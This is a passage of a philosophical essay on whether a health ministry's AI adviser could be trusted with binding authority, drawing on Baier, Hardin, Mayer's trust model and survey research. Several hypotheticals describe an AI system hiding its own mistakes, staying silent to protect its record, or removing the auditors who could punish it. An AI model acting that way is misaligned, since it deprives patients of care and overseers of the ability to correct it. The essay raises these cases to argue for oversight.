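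Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work and lets a coworker eat the leftovers. The coworker relies on her to bring lunch but does not trust her to, because she never agreed to feed anyone. If they had planned to share lunch the next day and she brought nothing, he could reasonably feel betrayed. The benefits officer took on a commitment with her job, whereas Madoff's victim had made no commitment to invest.

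Commitments are less helpful when something unexpected happens. Shemmer describes someone who agrees to look after a friend's baby for two hours. Half an hour after that, he has to catch a train to London for a meeting, but the parents don't come back. He could miss his meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour he hardly knows, or take her with him. Hawley says that a trustworthy person honours the spirit of her commitments, but the spirit of this one excludes only outrageous choices, such as selling the baby. Goodwill doesn't settle the matter either, because people disagree about what is good for a person. According to Shemmer, this is partly why Jones later gave up her own account.

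Shemmer argues that the babysitter should do what the parents would have wanted, given their aims, if they had foreseen the situation. He refines this rule to protect babysitters from excessive demands and irrational parents. The rule is sensible when both parents want much the same thing. In a sudden epidemic, however, rural patients might want their clinic to stay open while people in the city want its nurses. The system could try to infer what parliament would have wanted, but parliament may have been just as divided.

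Simpson thinks it is a mistake to look for one account of trust that covers spouses, babysitters and benefits officers, because people take a basic notion of trust and apply it inventively in different settings. If so, Baier could be right about marriages and Hawley about officials. The ministry would then need to know which kind of trust suits an authority over people it will never meet.

### Goodwill towards millions of strangers

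Goodwill in such an authority might mean affection for the people it governs. Baier remembers friendly village postmen who read her postcards and so knew where to deliver her letters after she had moved. Affection can improve a service when an official knows everyone who uses it. A health minister can't be fond of ten million people, but she can be fond of some of them, and that could bias her decisions, as affection did when the hospital manager overestimated her own hospital's need for a scanner.

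Impartial concern is a better candidate for the relevant kind of goodwill. An authority with this concern would want everyone to be healthy and would give a patient in a distant village the same weight as one in the capital. The danger is that it would exceed what it was entrusted to do, like a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple. An authority that cared only about health might conclude that warm houses prevent more illness than scanners do, and spend the hospital budget on boilers. Even if it were right about the boilers, it would be making decisions about housing, which nobody had entrusted to it.

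On a third reading, goodwill is commitment to an office, like the benefits officer's. This commitment keeps an authority to its own job but may make it apply rules too literally. Baier's example is Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, who broke no agreement but was untrustworthy because he insisted on the letter of one. An authority committed to its office can avoid this fault if it also serves the purpose of the rules. Whether a machine could have goodwill in any of these senses is a further question. Jones says that only agents can be trusted but allows that they may be "natural or artificial".

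Many decisions would be the same whichever kind of goodwill the system had, or if it had none. A system that aimed only to keep its developer's contract would still order enough flu vaccine, because a shortage would embarrass the developer.

Suppose parliament cuts the budget of ten hospitals by 5 per cent. Each has 20 million to spend, so an equal cut would take 1 million from each. Nine could manage, but the rural hospital would have to close its maternity ward at night. A system with impartial concern would spare the rural hospital and take about 1.1 million from each of the others. A system acting from affection would decide according to which hospital it was fond of. If the system were committed to its office, the result would depend on what the office was for. It would spare the ward if the law required maternity care within reach of every town, but equal cuts would satisfy it if the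 law required only that spending fall by 5 per cent. Baier discusses university administrators who spread cuts equally, and considers this usually a sign that they have stopped thinking about what their institution needs.

The difference would be greater if the system discovered its own mistake. Suppose it cancelled a screening programme last year and now finds, though nobody else has noticed, that the programme would have caught twelve cancers early. A system motivated by impartial concern would warn the patients at once. One committed to its office would report the mistake if the law required it, and probably even if lawmakers had only overlooked the requirement. One that aimed to keep its contract would say nothing, which would make its record look better.

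A carefully written law could therefore get from a committed official much of what patients would want from a caring one. Baier's later work supports relying on offices in this way. In 1991 she argued that people can design positions of power sensibly without first settling how selfish their rulers are, citing the term limit on American presidents. But she also pointed out that Americans appoint Supreme Court judges for life, with almost no outside check on how they interpret the law, and have to trust them to monitor themselves. The more decisions the ministry's system had to make without a rule or an inspector, the more patients would depend on it to care what happened to them, or at least to take the purpose of its office seriously.

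## Trust as a match of interests

Patients might not need the ministry's system to care about them if it had its own reasons to treat them well. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, based his account of trust on such reasons, most fully in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). They are a weaker requirement than Baier's goodwill and look easier to check, because outsiders can often work out what someone stands to gain or lose without knowing what she feels.

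### Encapsulated interest

Hardin calls his view trust as encapsulated interest. One person trusts another to do something when she thinks he values their continuing relationship and so has his own interest in taking her interests into account. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes Hardin's summary: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests."

For example, a restaurant owner buys fish every morning from the same merchant. The merchant could sell her yesterday's fish, and she probably wouldn't find out until lunch. He doesn't, because he wants her to come back tomorrow. She doesn't need to think he is fond of her, but he takes her interests into account. When a box smells doubtful, he puts it aside because she would mind.

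Baier used the example of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walk, to distinguish disappointment from betrayal. Hardin uses it to distinguish encapsulated interest from behaviour that merely happens to suit someone. For the neighbours to trust Kant, Hardin writes, would require his "having their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk" (quoted in Faulkner, *The Problem of Trust*, 2017). If Kant's doctor had told him to go out an hour later, he would have had no reason to hesitate on his neighbours' account, whereas the fish merchant would at least have to consider his customer before changing his hours.

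Like Kant's walks, the ministry's 970 good recommendations could be reliable for reasons unrelated to the people who relied on them.

### What it is worth to be asked again

Faulkner uses the trust game, an experiment with two players, to show how much depends on the continuing relationship. An investor has £100 and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that part by four, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400 equally, both end up with £200. But if they play only once, a trustee who wants only money will keep the £400, and an investor who expects this will send nothing. If they play every week, a trustee who keeps everything this week can expect nothing next week. The trustee therefore has an interest in treating the investor well, and on Hardin's account she can trust him.

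Some invented numbers illustrate how the prospect of future business could keep an adviser honest. Suppose an adviser gains 4 a year from being consulted, and values each year's gain at 0.9 times the previous year's. Next year's 4 is then worth 3.6 today, the following year's is worth 3.24, and the whole series adds up to 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36. A supplier offers the adviser 10 to recommend an overpriced scanner. If the client would find out and never come back, an adviser who accepted would give up 36 to gain 10, so even one who doesn't care about the client does better by giving honest advice.

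The result depends on the adviser being patient. If it valued each year at only 0.7 times the year before, its future business would be worth about 9.3, and it would take the 10. The result also depends on the client noticing the betrayal. If she would notice only one time in four, the adviser would risk an average loss of 9, and it would still take the 10. Baier's plumber, who damages the pipes and blames bad luck, is dangerous because his client might not notice the betrayal.

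A known end to the relationship does more damage. Suppose both sides know the adviser will work for only three more years after this one. Those years are worth about 9.8 to the adviser, so it takes the 10 now. But a client who foresees this will dismiss the adviser a year earlier, which removes the future business that would have kept it honest in that year too. Faulkner points out that once the players know which round is the last, the reason to cooperate disappears from that round and then from each earlier one.

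Other clients can make honesty more profitable for the adviser. If ten of them would also leave on hearing of a betrayal, the adviser would risk losing 396 instead of 36. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a Russell Sage Foundation volume, describes medieval Maghrebi traders who dealt with each other over long distances under shared rules. A trader who cheated stood to lose friends and status as well as income.

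People also behave better than these calculations predict. Faulkner reports that players mostly cooperate in the trust game even when they play only once with someone they know nothing about, and that they think trustees ought to return a share. So self-interest can't fully explain why people are trustworthy. But self-interest is the part of the explanation that one could hope to find in an adviser with no human upbringing.

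### When the client cannot leave

The bill would take away the client's power to stop asking the system for advice. The system would receive its 4 a year however it behaved, so it would lose nothing by betraying the client, and any gain would make betrayal worthwhile. An adviser that refused a bribe of 10 while officials could dismiss it would accept a bribe of 1 once they couldn't, even though its aims and skill hadn't changed.

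Parliament could still repeal the law, but if a betrayal had only a one in ten chance of leading to repeal, the system's expected loss would be 3.6. The chance would have to be above about 28 per cent for the expected loss to outweigh a gain of 10. The gain would probably grow too, since a system that spends the money itself doesn't have to persuade an official first. This is a strong reason to ensure that any power an AI system receives can be withdrawn in practice as well as on paper.

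Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, accepts that power can affect trust but warns against treating them as the same thing. In an example he takes from Hardin, one person holds a gun to another's head. The gunman can be so sure that his victim will obey that he doesn't need to trust her. She has no grounds for trusting him either, because nothing she can do affects what he gains, so he has no reason of his own to consider her interests. A large enough disparity of power therefore undermines Hardin's kind of trust in both directions.

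Smaller disparities need not have this effect. A surgeon has far more power than her patient during an operation, but the patient can sue her afterwards or warn his friends. The weaker party needs some way to punish bad treatment, and the stronger party may try to take that away. In his later book, *The Political Economy of Trust*, Farrell studies the Sicilian Mafia, whose members may have to work out whether an apparent friend is luring them somewhere quiet to strangle them. The two men may have done profitable business for years, but the killer need not fear that his victim will take his business elsewhere. An AI authority that could close the audit office could likewise remove the people who might punish it for a betrayal.

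In a more hopeful case from Hardin's edited collection *Distrust*, Margaret Levi, Matthew Moe and Theresa Buckley show that the National Labor Relations Board, an American agency, has not been able to overcome the distrust between unions and employers. Instead, it tries to equalise their power in negotiations. Parliament could similarly give patients some power over the system, perhaps by letting the system's budget lapse each year unless patients' representatives renewed it.

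### What citizens can know about a government

The restaurant owner knows roughly what the fish merchant would lose if she took her business elsewhere, but a patient doesn't know what officials would gain by closing her hospital, and most of them have no relationship with her to value. For such reasons, Hardin concluded that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies (quoted in Faulkner 2018, *Finding Trust in Government*).

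In *Government without trust* (2013), Hardin suggests that falling trust in government may not signal a major problem, because people have less need to trust the state when the economy depends less on state control. This argument offers little to people who still depend on the state, such as a patient waiting for a scan in a public hospital. Möllering replies in *Trust without knowledge?* (2013) that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. Faulkner thinks citizens can trust a government without calculating anyone's interests, since they can expect officials to do what officials ought to do.

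If Hardin is right, supporters of the bill have a good answer to anyone who demands that the AI system earn the public's trust before it gets power. Citizens have never trusted their health officials in his sense either. They may instead have confidence, which is assured reliance based on outside rules and checks rather than beliefs about motives. *Whom Can We Trust?* defends institutionalised distrust of government along these lines. Wary citizens keep officials responsive if the state is open enough for them to see what officials do, but much deeper distrust can make people stop cooperating altogether.

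Checks on people can do harm that checks on a machine might not. Faulkner cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that measures to make institutions transparent often undermine the trust they are supposed to restore. A conscientious nurse may resent an inspector who treats her as a suspect, and work less willingly afterwards. An AI system audited every day might well perform no worse.

But a check restrains only someone who has something to lose. The prospect of an election affects a minister who wants to keep her job, and the threat of prison affects nearly everyone. Citizens can't have the same confidence in an AI authority until someone explains what it, or the people behind it, would lose by treating them badly.

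### The model, the developer and the government

The model itself may have nothing to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents may lack the self-interest that economists and lawyers use to design incentives. A company can pay its manager in shares so that she cares about its future, but shares wouldn't motivate a system with no notion of its own interest. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes that developers don't design current systems with the explicit objective of incentive compatibility, where each party does best for itself by doing what the arrangement requires.

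Developers might be able to build in some self-interest, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this could create the conflicts of interest that the law on agents tries to solve. If engineers gave the ministry's system a desire to be consulted next year, it would have the stake that Hardin's account requires. It would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, as it might with the cancelled screening programme, and to make officials dependent on it. The stake might not last either, because developers replace models quickly. A model that cared only about its own future use would have little reason to behave well in the month before its replacement.

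The alternative is to train the system to aim directly at patients' health, so that it needs no further reason to take their interests into account. If the training succeeded, this would be better than encapsulated interest because it would not depend on the client being able to leave. But the ministry could not confirm that success by studying the system's incentives. It would again have to infer the system's aims, which Hardin's account seemed to make unnecessary.

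Developers certainly have interests, whereas their models may not. *AI loyalty* (2020) argued that many AI systems contained conflicts of interest that subtly benefited their creators or funders at users' expense, and that no rule required them to serve users as a doctor or lawyer must serve a client. It called a system loyal if its design minimised such conflicts, made the rest visible and put users' interests first. It also predicted that loyal systems would have a competitive advantage. That seems right where customers can tell a loyal system from a disloyal one, but less likely where the disloyalty consists of slightly favouring one scanner over another.

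The developer's interests depend heavily on who pays it and for what. If the ministry pays a yearly fee, the developer has a reason to want the ministry satisfied at renewal. A fee for each decision would reward the developer for finding more things to decide, much as a service that earns money from engagement benefits from keeping people on it longer. If the developer also sold advertising to scanner manufacturers, it could profit from a small bias in their favour without losing the ministry as a customer. Medicine has long had this problem. In *Whom Can We Trust?*, Stepanikova and colleagues discuss how patients may trust their doctors less when they suspect a conflict of interest behind a prescription or a laboratory test.

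*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes commercial and political pressures beyond any single contract. AI companies have an incentive to oppose some forms of regulation to protect future profits, and states compete to develop AI for its economic and strategic benefits. As the systems prove useful, companies come under more pressure to adopt them. These claims about incentives do not show that any particular developer has betrayed its customers, but they affect the calculation of whether betrayal is worthwhile. If a developer's lobbying weakened audits so that the ministry would notice a quarter of betrayals instead of half, the adviser's average loss would fall from 18 to 9, and the bribe of 10 would become worth taking.

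Competition between developers could bring a developer's interests closer to the ministry's or move them further apart. The threat of losing 36 is credible only if the ministry can switch to a rival. But a developer that fears it may not survive the next two years has less reason to protect its later income, like the adviser with a discount of 0.7. A law that gave binding power to one developer's system by name would remove the option to switch, which is the main benefit of competition, and might leave the financial pressure in place.

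Finally, the government that deploys the system might control it so closely that only the government's interests mattered. Patients would then depend on the government having a reason to look after them. The government needs votes, but it may not need the votes of these patients. If rural patients make up 8 per cent of voters and nearly all of them support the opposition, ministers lose very little by neglecting them, and an obedient AI system would carry out the neglect efficiently.

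The developer's interests can match the government's at the patients' expense. If a vaccination campaign failed a month before an election, ministers and the developer would both prefer the news to come out after the vote. The ministry could truthfully say that it trusted its supplier and had good reason to. For a patient to trust the arrangement in Hardin's sense, someone in it must have a reason to consider her interests, and she must be able to know that.

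### Is this only prediction?

Many philosophers think Hardin has described something other than trust. Faulkner calls it predictive trust, and gives the example of trusting someone to pay because he is afraid of what will happen if he doesn't. He contrasts this with waiting for a friend in a café. The person waiting predicts that his friend will come, but also thinks she ought to, since they agreed to meet and she knows he is there. If she stays home without an excuse, he can resent it. Lawrence Becker argued that the kind of trust Hardin describes is in the end no different from knowledge and power.

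Hardin can answer Becker with the gunman, who has plenty of knowledge and power but doesn't trust his victim. He can also point to Kant's neighbours, who predicted Kant's behaviour very well without trusting him. On Hardin's account, trust requires believing that the other person will act because he has reason to take the truster's interests into account. Encapsulated interest is therefore narrower than prediction in general.

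This account explains betrayal less well. Suppose the fish merchant plans to retire on Saturday and sells the restaurant bad fish on Friday. If his customer relied only on his interest in keeping her business, she misjudged his plans. Most people would say he also wronged her, and Faulkner's account explains this better, because she was entitled to expect decent fish even on his last day.

Appiah (2017), in *Trust and Entrustment*, adds that people in a close relationship can't keep track of everything they gain and lose from it, and normally look after each other without trying. He admits that the relationship may still be in their long-term interest, and that his friends might betray him for a million dollars. Hardin could accept most of this. His book also examines why people sometimes honour commitments that leave them worse off, so he needn't claim that all trustworthy people are calculating.

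Farrell, who builds on Hardin's work, worries that it becomes difficult to speak meaningfully of trust if institutional incentives explain everything people do. An AI system that spent honestly only because auditors were watching would deserve the ministry's confidence as long as they watched, but it is not obvious that calling this "trust" would add anything.

A patient should care what her prediction about the system rests on, even if she might not mind whether philosophers call her attitude trust or prediction as long as she gets her scan. If the system gave good advice because it or its developer wanted the ministry to keep asking for it, the system built its record under a condition that the bill would abolish. A system that cared about her health, or was committed to the purpose of its office, would still have a reason to treat her well once that condition was gone.

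## Ability, benevolence and integrity as separate grounds of trust

Baier and Hardin each tried to name the one thing that turns reliance into trust. Management researchers, who wanted to explain why employees trust one boss more than another, instead produced lists of qualities, some with as many as ten items. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that ability, benevolence and integrity cover most of what is on those lists. People judge the three separately, so a patient could be sure that the ministry's system has one of them and undecided about the others.

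### What each ground means

Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, so a company might trust an engineer with a difficult calculation but not with its most important customer.

Benevolence is the extent to which someone seems to want to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague although nobody requires or rewards it. Hardin's fish merchant would not be benevolent if he cared only about future sales, even if his fish were fresh. Benevolence is close to Baier's goodwill but suggests a specific attachment to the person who trusts.

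Integrity is adherence to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because a manager may consistently put himself first. People judge someone's integrity by, for example, whether his actions match his words and what others credibly report about him.

Someone can have any two of these qualities and lack the third. A regional health director who is honest and devoted to her patients but can't read a statistical report may send vaccines to the wrong towns. A benefits officer who does her job properly without caring about the applicants has ability and integrity but lacks benevolence. An applicant would trust her to calculate his payment, but he might not ask her for advice about a mistake in last year's claim. A highly skilled hospital administrator might love his home town so much that he falsifies a waiting list to get it a new ward.

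The administrator shows what integrity adds to goodwill. His neighbours benefit from his goodwill, but they know how he treats people he cares about less and may wonder how long they will stay in favour. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar manager who looks after one employee at other people's expense. They think the employee's trust in him would depend partly on how trusting she is in general.

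Integrity also covers a case that Hardin's account handles badly. The fish merchant who retires on Saturday has nothing to gain from treating his customers well on Friday, but a merchant with integrity would still refuse to sell them bad fish. Integrity also explains why applicants trust the benefits officer, without stretching the meaning of "goodwill".

But integrity in this sense depends on who is judging. Suppose the ministry's system always spends money where it will save the most years of life. A patient in the city may admire that principle, while a patient in a remote village, who would lose her clinic under it, finds it unacceptable. By definition, the system then has integrity for the first patient but not for the second, although its conduct is the same. Two employees who disagree like this about a manager can each decide how much to confide in him, but both patients would have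 to obey the same system.

### From trust to taking a risk

In the 1995 model, trust depends on judgments of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the trusting person's propensity to trust, a fairly stable readiness to trust other people. Propensity matters most before the person knows anything about the other party. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This willingness involves no risk until the person acts on it, as when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account alone.

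People act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation, such as how much they could lose. Suppose a patient's trust in the ministry's system is 6 on an imaginary scale. She will let it order vaccines if she rates the risk of that at 3, but she won't let it close maternity wards if she rates that risk at 8. Her trust in the system hasn't changed, so she could welcome it as an adviser and still oppose the bill without being inconsistent.

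As in Hardin's account, predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news from him.

Mayer and colleagues also expected the relative importance of the grounds to change over time. At the start of a relationship, people can learn about someone's integrity from third parties, but they know little about his benevolence towards them. Benevolence becomes more important as they deal with him directly. Most patients would never deal directly with the ministry's system, so if the model applies to them at all, they would stay at the early stage, where integrity matters more. But Mayer and colleagues warn that they designed the model for two specific parties in an organisation and that it may not hold elsewhere.

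### Measuring the three grounds

Researchers measure perceived ability, benevolence and integrity by asking people how much they agree with statements about the party in question. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model in a 14-month study of employees' trust in top management. During nine of those months, they compared trust before and after the introduction of an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Trust rose, and these three perceptions statistically accounted for the link between employees' opinions of the system and their trust.

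Mayer and Davis used 17 statements to measure ability, benevolence and integrity. One ability statement is that the other party "is well qualified". The benevolence statements include "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me", and the integrity statements include "I like [the trustee's] values". Mayer and Davis measured trust separately, for example by asking whether an employee would be comfortable giving management a task critical to her even if she could not monitor what management did.

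If people who rate a manager as able almost always rate him as kind and honest too, the scales for ability, benevolence and integrity might measure a single general impression. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined results from 132 independent samples, mostly to test whether each ground contributes separately to trust. After correction for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.62 with integrity.

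Given these correlations, the three judgments must overlap a good deal. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that each ground could account for by itself, which is about 45 per cent for ability, 40 per cent for benevolence and 38 per cent for integrity. If the judgments were unrelated, together they would account for 123 per cent of the variation, which is impossible.

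Ability, benevolence and integrity each predict trust separately. Colquitt and colleagues estimated how much trust changes with each ground when the other two and the person's propensity to trust stay the same. The weights were 0.39 for ability, 0.26 for benevolence and 0.15 for integrity, all statistically significant. Propensity had a weight of 0.12. So if two employees agree about a manager's skill and honesty, but only one thinks he cares about her, she will tend to trust him more.

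Integrity may matter more in an authority than its low weight suggests. In samples about leaders, integrity had a correlation of 0.67 with trust, compared with 0.13 in samples about co-workers. The second figure comes from four samples whose results varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But it would make sense for people to care more about the principles of someone who can give them orders, and the bill would give the ministry's system, which now works much like a colleague, a role much like a boss's.

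The meta-analysis also covers the last step of the model, from trust to risk. Colquitt and colleagues counted behaviours such as delegating an important task, choosing not to monitor someone and deferring to him as taking a risk. The bill would involve all three. Trust correlated at 0.42 with such behaviour. Ability and integrity were still linked to it after controlling for trust, with weights of 0.12 and 0.15. People apparently sometimes hand over a task because the other party is good at it, whether or not they trust him in the sense the surveys measure.

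### Asking about governments and machines

A citizen can't easily say whether a government department would go out of its way to help her personally. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies published a scale in 2017 for measuring trust in public bodies, and *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* adapts statements from it. "The municipality is expert" becomes a statement that the federal government has enough expertise to lead the country. For benevolence, people say whether the government acts in the best interest of citizens and will do its best to help those who need it. Benevolence thus changes from a mentor's attachment to one younger colleague into concern for citizens in general, which suits an official much better.

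The TGM also includes the statement that the government makes decisions that support citizens' autonomy. This statement came from the qualitative research behind the measure and has no counterpart in the older scale. A government could be expert, caring and honest and still score poorly on it if it left people very little to decide for themselves.

Surveys about AI often reduce each ground to one question. *From tools to thieves (2025)*, a study of the metaphors people use for AI, drew on about 13,000 survey responses. Its statement for ability was that AI will produce accurate output, for benevolence that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and for integrity that AI will be safe and secure to use. Someone could agree with all three because she thinks AI is a well-made product, without believing that it has principles or wishes people well. A good lock, for example, is safe and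 secure and has a positive effect on most people, but nobody thinks it has principles or goodwill.

The study then combined the three answers into a single trust index, which is reasonable for tracking public opinion but hides any difference between the grounds. It did the same with willingness to adopt AI. One question was about relying on information AI provides, and another was about depending on decisions AI makes. These are close to advice and authority, and a person entirely willing to accept the first but not the second at all would get a middling score.

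### How people judge AI in public roles

Experiments that compare AI with human officials have distinguished more sharply between advice and authority. In a German experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked citizens about AI and human decision-makers in public administration. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)*, a review of research on public attitudes, people regarded AI as less legitimate than humans overall. They considered it more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and they consistently considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate.

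This is some evidence that the ministry's patients would accept the adviser and reject the bill, but it doesn't show which ground of trust they would find lacking, because taking the human out of the decision changes several things at once. People might doubt the machine's ability, thinking that it makes more mistakes on its own. They might doubt its benevolence, thinking that it would ignore a desperate case, or its integrity, thinking that it would bend to whoever runs it. They might also believe that it has all three qualities and still has no right to rule them, which would be close to Estlund's objection to the expert who claims to be boss.

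A later experiment points to something outside the three grounds, which is people's sense of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government (2025)* presented people with government tasks that human officials either managed alone or carried out with AI assistance. When the description emphasised the practical benefits of AI in routine work, trust in government was higher than with human officials alone (coefficient 0.36, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.43), though it remained moderate overall. Yet people also felt that they had less control in every area of government the experiment covered.

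The paper's statements about trust are hard to reconcile, because it also reports that all three AI conditions reduced institutional trust compared with the human condition. The loss of control is the clearer result, and it occurred even though the AI was only assisting. Evidence of competence seems able to make people more willing to rely on a government while making them feel less in control of it, which fits the TGM's separate statement about autonomy. A bill that made the system's decisions binding would presumably worsen the loss of control, and a better record of advice would not repair it.

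Governments also can't easily supply the missing grounds for trust by announcing them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium in which Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues gave citizens general information about ethical AI. The information had little effect on their trust, on how trustworthy they thought the government's AI projects were, or on their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government or in AI and their worries about privacy predicted their answers better. This looks like an effect of propensity to trust, though scepticism may also be a sensible response to a public body that vouches for its own ethics. A 2024 Portuguese survey found that people thought transparency and strong regulation were the most important elements in building trust in government AI, and both give citizens something to rely on besides the government's word.

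### Does ability spill over?

The ministry's record is direct evidence only of the system's ability. If reading it also led people to think the system was kind and principled, the record would have increased their trust partly through conclusions it doesn't directly support.

Mayer and colleagues give a reason to expect this. In their model, the outcome of taking a risk on someone changes how people see that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. A manager whose employee does a critical task well may credit the employee's skill, loyalty or sense of duty, depending on the situation. Similarly, after 970 good recommendations, a minister might conclude that the system "looks after us".

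The effect could be considerable. Suppose that reading the record raises a patient's opinion of the system's ability by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings usually vary. If the weights from workplaces applied to her and reflected cause and effect, her trust would rise by 0.39 standard deviations. If her opinions of its benevolence and integrity also rose by half a standard deviation each, only because she was impressed, her trust would rise by about 0.60 in total (0.39 + 0.13 + 0.075). About a third of that increase would come from her higher opinion of qualities she has no evidence for.

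If such spillover were common, it would explain why the three judgments overlap in workplace surveys, but there are other possible explanations. Able managers may be kinder on average, perhaps because they are under less strain, and some employees may give high marks for everything. Mayer and Davis's appraisal study doesn't settle the matter, because managers who adopt a fairer appraisal system give employees real evidence of their competence, concern and fairness at once.

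A better test would randomly assign people to read that an AI adviser had been right on either 970 or 800 of 1,000 decisions, and give both groups the same description of its aims. If the group that read about the better record rated the adviser as more benevolent, the difference could only have come from that record. Half of each group could then consider the system as an adviser and half as an authority, to see whether benevolence matters more when people can't refuse its decisions.

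People can also perceive benevolence without any display of skill. Mayer and colleagues note that an employee will think a new supervisor more benevolent if the supervisor seems to share her attitudes. Similarly, an official who has long wanted more rural scanners might feel that a system recommending them was on her side. But the system could make the same recommendation without caring about her or anyone in the countryside, and without trying to flatter her.

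Close supervision may have the opposite effect. According to Mayer and colleagues, when an organisation controls its staff strictly, people may attribute the staff's good behaviour to the controls. Officials checked all 1,000 of the system's recommendations, so a thoughtful patient might attribute its good behaviour more to the officials than to the system. The record would then raise her opinion of its ability but not of its benevolence, which seems the more accurate reading.

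### Perceived and actual trustworthiness

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of the trusted party and for the truster's perception of it. The scales above all measure only the perception, so even a high benevolence score for the ministry's system would be poor evidence that it deserved patients' trust.

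Some researchers therefore study whether people use AI well rather than what they say about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of "appropriate reliance", which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. It reports evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. An official who accepted all 1,000 recommendations from a system that made 30 mistakes would be right 970 times, but she would have missed all 30 mistakes, so her high accuracy would not show that she could tell good advice from bad.

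Improving this kind of judgment has proved difficult. Of the interventions that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven improved appropriate reliance, five reduced it and six had no explicit effect. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so experienced health officials might do better.

Appropriate reliance is more useful for the ministry to measure than trust, because it compares people's choices with the correct answers. However, it does not account for the system's aims, and the ministry could measure it only while officials were free to reject the system's advice.

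## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Surveys about trust in AI assume that an AI system is the kind of thing people can trust, which several philosophers deny. In their view, people can rely on a machine, as they rely on seat belts, but calling it trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like calling a number blue. On this view, a patient who opposed the ministry's bill because she distrusted the system would need another reason.

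In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, which reprints part of his article.

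### The argument that trust does not fit machines

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) identifies five components in the main accounts of trust. For example, a patient who trusts her surgeon is confident that he will operate well, believes he is competent and has the right kind of motive, is vulnerable to what he does, and could be betrayed by him. Ryan accepts that confidence, competence and vulnerability can be present when people use AI, but denies that an AI system could betray anyone or have the right kind of motive.

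Ryan considers three accounts of trust, which differ over betrayal and motive. On what he calls the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from their past conduct that they will do something, whatever their motive. AI systems can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, and he could disappoint them, but he couldn't betray them because they never trusted him. Ryan also cites Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may disagree about whether to trust that person.

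The affective account requires goodwill, as Baier's does. Ryan grants that engineers can program a system to imitate emotions but denies that it can feel anything, and concludes that its decisions do not matter to it. On the normative account, the trusted party must be able to understand what it ought to do and take the blame for failing to do it. Ryan discusses a story in which Herman Tavani tells the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no alternative.

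Ryan also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who make and use it. He thinks users of the auction site eBay rely on its software but trust the company. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns against assigning responsibility to things that cannot bear it.

The philosopher Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches the same conclusion by considering what trust is for. People need each other's help, and trustworthy people have an extra reason to help when they know someone is counting on them. A car is no less likely to break down because its driver trusts it, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to people who trust it. Dogs and institutions can respond to trust, so people can trust them. On this view, a hospital whose staff were indifferent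 to patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it provided perfect care.

That requirement may be too strict for officials. A benefits officer who reads every file carefully out of professional pride would do so whether or not applicants trusted her. If they are right to trust her, then a person can be trustworthy without being moved by others' trust.

Language models are also a harder case than cars, because what they write depends on what people write to them. If an official tells the ministry's system that a village is counting on its answer, the system may well produce a more careful one. But it could be copying a pattern in its training text, where people take more care when others depend on them, without giving the village's needs any extra weight. The ministry would learn more by checking whether the system still protected the village when nobody had mentioned it.

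### What the argument assumes about machines

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reduce the usual argument to three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems lack motivations, goodwill and moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

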